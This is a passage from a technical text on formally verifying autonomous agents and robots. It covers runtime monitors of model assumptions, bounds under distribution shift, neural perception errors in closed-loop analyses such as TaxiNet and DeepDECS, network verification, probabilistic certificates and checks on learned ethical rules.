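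The monitor in this system observes the beliefs that sensors pass to the agent. If a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate, the driver's acceleration violates no assumption and the monitor raises no alert. The proof about the 500-feet rule does not cover sensor errors either.

Other researchers monitor a system's physical behaviour. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the fact that any model of a physical system deviates from the real world. If the system fits the model, the properties proved about the model also hold for the system. Otherwise, they write, "all bets are off". ModelPlex therefore combines a proof made in advance with checks during operation. On the simulated aircraft that avoids others, such a monitor could have compared the actual turns with the simple model's instant turns and reported the mismatch at once.

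*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof from the model to the program that runs on the robot. The researchers used three theorem provers, one of which checks another, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the model describes the physical environment faithfully. The researchers state this assumption explicitly, and verified monitors check it during every run, which is a practical response to Fetzer's objection.

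### What happens after an alarm

When a monitor reports a broken assumption, the guarantee no longer covers the current run. Ferrando and colleagues say the system is then in an unverified state. During testing, engineers can revise the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. In use, the system can hand control to a person or a failsafe, or try to work out whether its current situation is safe. Their experiment ended at the error message, so it tested none of these responses.

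An alarm may also come too late. Suppose the hospital adds a monitor for trolleys that appear in front of the moving robot at the fire exit. The monitor would detect the trolley immediately, but the robot cannot reverse, so it could only call someone to move the trolley. A driverless car can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Any fallback also needs evidence that it is safe in the conditions that caused the alarm, which the original proof does not provide.

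Ferrando and colleagues also point out that a broken assumption is not always dangerous. A driver who presses both pedals at once breaks an assumption, but the car may still be safe. Too many alarms about harmless violations could lead people to ignore the monitor.

Calculating the assumption instead of writing it by hand can reduce false alarms. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides a system into a part that engineers can model and a neural network that they cannot easily verify. An algorithm then derives the weakest assumption about the network's outputs sufficient to prove the required property. A monitor built from this assumption restricts the network no more than the proof requires.

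A wrong probability is much harder to detect than an event the model wrongly rules out. A single waking beside a route where the model rules out wakings refutes the model. But a waking in the corridor is compatible with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, so the monitor has to count wakings over many trips. It could raise an alarm after 16 or more wakings in 50 corridor trips. This rule would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the true probability is 0.2, and would detect a change to 0.4 about 90% of the time. But the constrained policy takes the corridor on only a quarter of nights, so 50 trips take more than six months. By then, if the probability is 0.4, the robot would have woken about 20 patients instead of ten.

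Some agents could repair their own plans after detecting a change. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes an architecture in which the agent compares each action's effects with those it expected. If an action stops working, for example because a wheel is damaged, the agent can try it again or replace it with another and adjust its plans. The paper assumes that the changed agent must then be verified again to preserve its safety properties. For some of the agents described earlier, this would take days, so a robot mid-task would have to wait or continue without a proof.

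Dennis and colleagues state their assumptions about the environment separately, so engineers who learn something new about a sensor can revise the assumption and repeat only the deductions that use it. They need to repeat the model check only when the agent's own program changes.

### Familiar situations in new proportions, and new situations

A proof over all inputs holds however often each input occurs. An aircraft that runs low on fuel on every flight chooses its landing sites as correctly as one that runs low once a year. But the outcomes may be much worse. If low fuel becomes ten times as common, the aircraft lands on public roads far more often, even though each choice still satisfies the proven property.

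The proof depends on what the inputs can describe. In their paper on Ethan, Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know every context in advance. If the aircraft has to land on the deck of a ship and none of its contexts describes this, no concern applies, so the planner receives an empty list and returns every plan with an empty annotation. The agent then treats all the plans as equally ethical. The verified formulas remain true because they restrict only plans that violate a concern.

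A monitor could detect this case by checking that at least one context always applies, but it would miss a new situation that fits an old description. For example, landing in a nature reserve still counts as landing, even if the ranking contains no concern about damage to the habitat.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar context could have its own software agent. The aircraft would send this agent its general concerns, such as not harming people, and receive a list of the outcomes that would violate them in that context. The aircraft would not have to reveal how it ranks the concerns. They leave this idea to future work. It would require both agents to interpret the concerns in the same way. The proof would take the list as given, as it does its other inputs, so an omission would have the same effect as an incomplete annotation.

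A confidence guarantee does depend on frequencies. The 59 quiet trial deliveries put the probability of waking someone on the longer route at no more than 0.05, but only for the mix of nights in the trials. Seldonian tests on held-out data have the same limitation. If conditions change, the safest response is to collect data under the new conditions and repeat the test.

If engineers cannot do this, they may be able to bound how much the conditions have changed. Suppose the ward was full on 10% of the trial nights and will now be full on 20%. If no kind of night becomes more than twice as common, the probability of a waking can at most double, so the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.10. If the engineers know only that the old and new mixes of nights are within a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound rises to 0.15. Both calculations assume that the probability of a waking on each kind of night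 stays the same. If that probability is 0.32 on full nights and 0.02 on others, the overall probability rises from 0.05 to 0.08, which is within both bounds.

Methods for bounded shift build such a limit into the test, so that a policy passes only if it would be acceptable under every mix within the limit. Engineers can similarly adjust conformal prediction, which uses past measurements to bound the next one. Suppose the robot has recorded its noise on 99 trips. If the next trip comes from the same conditions, the probability that it is louder than the fifth loudest recorded trip is at most 5%. If the noise distribution may have shifted by up to 0.03 in total variation distance, that probability is at most 8%.

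Data are still needed even when the new mix of nights is known exactly. About six of the 59 trial deliveries would have been on full nights, and six deliveries without a waking show only that the probability of a waking on such nights is below 0.39. The trials give no bound for a kind of night that never occurred in them, because even one occurrence makes that kind infinitely more common than before.

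The limit on the shift is also an assumption, but the hospital can monitor it by recording every night whether the ward is full, without waiting for anyone to wake. Over 100 nights, a doubling would raise the number of full nights from about 10 to about 20, which is hard to miss. Wakings would rise only from about five to about eight, which could easily be chance.

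## Learned perception, planners and policies inside a verified agent

The hospital can check its records to see how full a ward is, but a robot that has to see whether a bed is occupied would normally use a neural network trained on images. Such networks make mistakes that nobody can list in advance. Engineers can still verify the program around the network, but what their proof establishes depends on whether the network supplies the agent's beliefs, annotates its plans or chooses its actions.

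### Beliefs from a classifier

A proof about a BDI agent's choices remains valid when a neural network supplies the beliefs, but it guarantees the right choice for the actual situation only if those beliefs are correct. The network's error rate gives the probability that this condition holds.

Suppose the hospital robot reads its camera 30 times per delivery, and each reading has a 0.001 probability of giving it a false belief. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false belief per delivery is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. In the other 97% or so of deliveries, the beliefs are true, so every choice that is right given the beliefs is also right given the facts. The exhaustive guarantee about beliefs and choices therefore yields a probabilistic guarantee about facts and choices.

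Errors in the 30 readings are probably not independent, because the readings share a camera, lighting and often a patient. A blanket that hides the patient in one image will probably hide her in the next. The 3% still holds, since the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the 30 separate probabilities. But dependence matters when engineers rely on one reading to correct another. The estimate that the two sensors both miss a patient only once in a million deliveries assumes independent errors, and if those errors had a common cause, both might miss the patient once in a thousand.

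The error rate can also vary with conditions. A network that is wrong once in a thousand readings on average might be wrong once in a hundred in a dark corridor. Even with independent errors, the agent would hold a false belief during about 26% of deliveries there.

Some methods assume a limit on the size of the error instead of an error rate. The vision-based controller in *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans for perception errors up to a fixed bound, and in one experiment 99.8% of the errors along the trajectory were within that bound. A proof that uses such a bound applies to a run only if every error in the run is within it. If each reading independently had a 99.8% chance of meeting this condition, the proof would apply to about 94% of runs with 30 readings.

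### Following errors around the loop

Many false beliefs do no harm because the next reading corrects them in time. To find out how often errors lead to harm, engineers have to trace them from the camera to the controller, to the machine's movement and back to the camera. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead.

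Nobody can write a precise model of every image the camera might take, so the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured errors. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, grouped the positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counted how often TaxiNet reported each class for each true class. For example, in the 7,035 images where the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet reported this correctly for 67.5%, but reported a heading to one side for 30.4% and to the other for 2.1%.

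These frequencies became transition probabilities in a Markov model of the whole loop. PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction. The model's size depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the calculation took less than a tenth of a second even for 30 steps.

The published figures imply that an aircraft starting on the centre line and heading straight will break the 35-degree heading limit within two moves in about one run out of a hundred, even though the controller responds correctly to TaxiNet's output. The aircraft should keep going straight, but TaxiNet's errors cause the controller to turn it right with probability 0.266. The controller then turns it right again with probability 0.037, which takes it past the limit. The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about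 0.0098, and errors to the left add almost nothing.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks inside the network for patterns that accompanied errors on a separate set of images. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, and the system takes a new image after each rejection. Among the images the guard accepts, TaxiNet's accuracy on heading rises from 70% to 76%. The same two-move calculation then gives 0.0043 instead of 0.0098.

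If the guard rejects ten images in a row, the system aborts. In the model, each image is rejected independently with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about three in a hundred million. But if glare on the lens caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the next nine too, and the aircraft would stop far more often than the model predicts.

The measured frequencies are uncertain. TaxiNet was tested on 629 images taken far to the right of the line and never placed one on the left, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of this error could still be about 0.5%. To account for this kind of uncertainty, the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the whole loop, but they could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. Even then they had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. In a shorter test, including these transitions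 made little difference.

### Bright light and dark

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption by dividing TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network was right about the heading in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers built a separate model for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far during two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts in the correct position with probability at least 0.9.

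| Light in the two periods | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled model samples the lighting condition again at every step, as if the lighting could change from one step to the next. Its estimate is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and just over half the correct figure for one that taxis in the dark. An operator who relied on it might ground safe flights and permit dangerous ones.

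Engineers may not know in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting conditions that every kind of period preserves. If the probability of an error in a single period is at most ε from any starting condition in the set, then for k periods in any order it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This rule doesn't require errors within a period to be independent. In the paper's small example, a system fails with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from another, and starts in each state with probability at most 0.7. The paper gives ε as 0.15, but if the system starts in the first state with probability 0.7, it fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. With the corrected ε, the bound for three periods is about 0.43.

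The method needs an expert to identify the conditions and supply images for each one. If the expert leaves out fog, for example, the bound does not apply to an aircraft taxiing in fog.

### Designing a controller around the errors

A table of errors can also help engineers design a controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) present one such method, DeepDECS, in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*. In their main example, a robot travels between waypoints where it may meet another moving machine. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The journey must be collision-free with probability at least 0.9, and the designers also want it to be fast.

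DeepDECS runs quick checks on each prediction and records the network's errors separately for predictions that pass and fail. One check is whether the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. The results were:

| | Prediction passes | Prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases | 28,843 | 20,157 |
| Correct when on a collision course | 93% | 89% |
| Correct when not on a collision course | 95% | 50% |

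The paper describes the test data as a fifth of 20,000 simulated cases, or 4,000, which does not match these 49,000, so it is unclear exactly where the error rates come from.

A controller can use the check to decide when to act on the network's prediction. In the researchers' model, another machine is nearby 80% of the time, and when one is nearby, it is on a collision course 25% of the time. With the error rates above, and independent errors at each look, a robot that goes whenever the network predicts no collision, and otherwise waits and looks again, collides at 2.8% of waypoints and waits 0.46 times on average. If it goes only when the prediction also passes the check, it collides at 1.2% of waypoints and waits 0.81 times on average.

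DeepDECS searches many such rules, including ones that wait with a certain probability, and uses PRISM to evaluate each one. It keeps those that meet the limit and that no other rule beats on both safety and speed. For comparison, the researchers also designed controllers as though the network were always right, and the predicted results for these differed considerably from the actual ones. In a second application, which alerts inattentive drivers, even their predicted results did not meet the limits on risk and nuisance.

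Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check cannot make the best available controller worse. A controller can ignore a useless check, and it can benefit from one that is reliably wrong by doing the opposite. But the theorem assumes the error rates are known exactly. In practice they are estimated from test data, and each additional yes-or-no check doubles the number of groups that data is split into, so the estimates for each group become less reliable.

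The guarantee applies only to conditions that the test data represent. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and then used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS so that, when its network changes, a system can design a new controller using the new network's measured errors. In the snow example, this would help only after someone had collected and labelled images of snowy conditions.

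### Annotations from a learned predictor

In the work on Ethan, researchers wrote the plans and their annotations by hand. A learned predictor or a language model could supply them for unforeseen situations. Dennis and Fisher propose an architecture that would allow this. Separate components each assess one ethical feature of a plan, such as safety or privacy, and pass their results to an "ethical arbiter" that makes the choice. Engineers can then verify the arbiter separately from the components' accuracy.

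If the model checker has tried every possible annotation, the arbiter is guaranteed to obey its ranking whatever supplies the annotations, even a predictor that produces them at random. The arbiter could still pass over a plan that was really better, because ruling that out requires the annotations to be correct.

The chosen plan is also more likely to have a wrong annotation than a typical plan is. Suppose a language model proposes ten plans for landing an aircraft, nine of which endanger people. A predictor overlooks the danger in each of these with probability 0.05, independently, and always assesses the safe plan correctly. The agent picks at random among the plans that appear to endanger nobody. It then chooses a dangerous plan with probability

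1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰) / (10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

The predictor misses one danger in twenty, but one landing in five endangers people, because the agent prefers the plans whose dangers the predictor missed. Asking the language model for more plans would make this worse unless some of the extra plans were safe. Engineers should therefore measure the predictor's errors on the plans the agent chooses, as well as on plans in general.

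A second predictor can help if the agent treats a concern as present whenever either one predicts it. If their errors are independent, both miss a danger with probability 0.0025, and the agent chooses a dangerous plan in about 1% of landings. Two predictors trained on the same data would probably miss many of the same dangers, so the improvement could be much smaller.

Language models raise a further problem because they produce free text. The verified agent needs a translator that accepts only known actions and concerns, and the designers must decide what happens to everything else. If the translator turns an answer it cannot parse into an empty annotation, the unassessed plan will look like the most ethical one. Treating such a plan as violating the worst concern would be safer, although the agent might then reject a harmless plan in favour of a harmful one.

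The agent can also check a proposed action against a formal rule before carrying it out. One such rule is that an aircraft may not taxi without permission from air traffic control. If permission arrives as a digital message in a fixed format, ordinary software can record it, and a model checker can prove that the agent never taxies without permission, whatever the language model proposes. If the language model is also used to interpret radio speech and determine whether the controller gave permission, the proof again depends on a learned belief.

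### Proving a property of the network itself

When a neural network chooses the actions, there may be no symbolic choice for a BDI proof to cover. Engineers can put a shield around the network or try to prove properties of the network itself. Most neural-network verification checks whether every input in a given region produces an output in a given set.

Suppose the hospital robot must slow down within a metre of a sleeping patient. Its network receives the distance x in metres and calculates

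y = 0.2 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5).

The robot slows down when y is positive, so the engineers need to prove that y is positive for every x from 0 to 1. They can start by finding the ranges of h₁ and h₂ separately. h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5, so y is at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. This bound is too low to prove the property because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which never occur at the same distance.

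Splitting the region at 0.5 solves the problem. For smaller distances, h₂ is 0, so y is at least 0.2. For larger distances, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.2. The property therefore holds at every distance, including those that testing would not cover.

Each max(0, …) unit has two possible cases, so a network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by splitting into cases only where their bounds are too loose. Researchers have compared the tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Watson and colleagues write that neural-network verification generally works only for networks of modest size. The size of the input region also matters, and a tool may succeed on a large network with a tiny region but fail on a smaller network with a wide one.

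For camera images, engineers often prove only local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input changes the network's answer. One of the checks in DeepDECS proves this for each input as it arrives, using a bound L on how fast the gap between the network's scores can change. If the leading score is ahead by 0.3 and L is 5, no change smaller than 0.3/5 = 0.06 can alter the answer. The check required a radius of 0.05, so this input would pass. A robust prediction can still be wrong, for example if the network mistakes a patient for a pile of laundry, so DeepDECS also measures how often predictions that pass the check are right.

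### Which ethical concerns fit this form

The rule about slowing down can be written formally because its input is a distance, which engineers can express in a formula. If the input were a camera image, they would need a formula that covers every image containing a sleeping patient, and such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary.

Engineers can exhaustively check a network against a ranking of concerns if its inputs are annotations of which concerns each plan violates. Suppose a network has to choose among three plans, and each plan may violate any of four concerns. The network then has 12 yes-or-no inputs, with only 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations. Engineers can run every combination and compare the network's choice with the ranking, without a special verification tool. A learned component can therefore have the same exhaustive guarantee as a BDI program, although writing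 the program would be easier in such a simple case.

Equal treatment can also be verified, but the proof needs two copies of the network. To prove that a triage robot ignores a patient's nationality, engineers give both copies the same medical data but different nationalities, then prove that the outputs are always equal. The proof does not rule out that the medical data themselves contain information about nationality.

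Many concerns are about what happens after the action, such as whether a patient wakes or a person loses the chance to refuse. A formula about the network's inputs and outputs cannot express these without a model of how the world responds.

### Certificates for systems that involve chance

If the model of the world includes chance, engineers can use a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state. It must satisfy these conditions:

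- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state where a violation has occurred.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching a violation is then at most the value of V in the starting state. If V starts at 0.2 and cannot rise on average, it can reach 1 in at most a fifth of runs.

When the robot tries the door beside the sleeping patient, the door bangs and wakes the patient with probability 0.1, sticks with probability 0.2 and opens quietly with probability 0.7. Suppose V is 1 after the patient wakes, 0 after a quiet opening and 0.2 while the robot is at the door. The expected value of V after an attempt is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.14. This is below 0.2, so V is a valid certificate and the probability of waking the patient is at most 0.2. The lowest value at the door that would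 pass is 0.125, which is the exact probability. A value of 0.1 fails because the expected value after an attempt would be 0.12, which is higher.

A certificate is unnecessary for a model this small, but a robot that moves through a room has infinitely many states. Researchers can train one neural network to act and another to serve as V. If V fails the conditions in some state, they add that state to the training data and try again. The guarantee comes from checking the conditions in every state, so it doesn't depend on how V was found.

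This check takes the most computation. One method tests a grid of states and uses a bound on how fast the functions change to cover the states between them. Suppose the third condition holds with a margin of 0.05 at every grid point, and this margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. To cover every state, the grid must then have a point within 0.025 of each one. If each dimension is 10 units long, a square grid needs about 80,000 points in two dimensions but more than 10¹⁶ in six.

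The certificate also relies on the transition probabilities. If the door bangs with probability 0.2 and opens quietly with probability 0.6, the expected value after an attempt is 0.24. This exceeds the 0.2 that the certificate assigns at the door, so the certificate is invalid. The true probability of a waking is 0.25.

### Rules that a machine learns and writes down

Some systems learn explicit rules instead of network weights. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, which learns a principle from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. To compare two actions, it scores each one on every ethical feature and subtracts one action's scores from the other's. The principle consists of inequalities that divide the possible differences into regions and specify which action is preferable in each. In one application, a small humanoid robot uses a principle with 13 regions to choose among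 six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication. The robot can explain a choice by citing the relevant inequalities.

Engineers can check such a principle for mistakes that are hard to see in the individual judgements. Suppose a system learns to prefer the safer action if the difference in safety is at least 2, and the more private one otherwise. It then compares these actions:

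| Action | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The system prefers B to A and C to B because each protects privacy better, but it prefers A to C because A is safer. Each preference may be reasonable, but together they leave no best action. The governor with Asimov's laws selected no action when it received comparisons like these. If the scores have a finite range, a program can search every set of three actions for such cycles before the principle goes into use.

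Engineers do not have to repeat every proof when the rules change. Four concerns can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are possible, and three plans, each annotated with any subset of those concerns, can be annotated in 4,096 ways. A model checker could verify the decision program for all 307,200 combinations, fewer than five times as many cases as AJPF explored for the consequence engine. The program would then follow any newly learned ranking of those concerns, but the ranking itself could still be bad, so Dennis and Fisher suggest checking learned rules again against standard scenarios.

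Suppose a smart home chooses the action with the highest total utility. In a fire at night, it turns on the lights and evacuates the family, which scores 10 for the evacuation and −1 for the lights, a total of 9. If its owner keeps switching off lights over the winter, the home might learn a value of −12 instead of −1 for having them on. The same response would then score −2, below the 0 for doing nothing, so the home would do nothing in a fire, even though its decision program has not changed.

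Testing the home on a standard scenario with a fire at night would catch this before the new value took effect. The home could then keep the old value and ask its owner. The scenarios must stay separate from the data the home learns from, or it might learn to handle those scenarios correctly and still fail in similar ones. The home would also need to repeat the check after every change in value, however small, because the response to the fire fails as soon as the value for the lights falls below −10.
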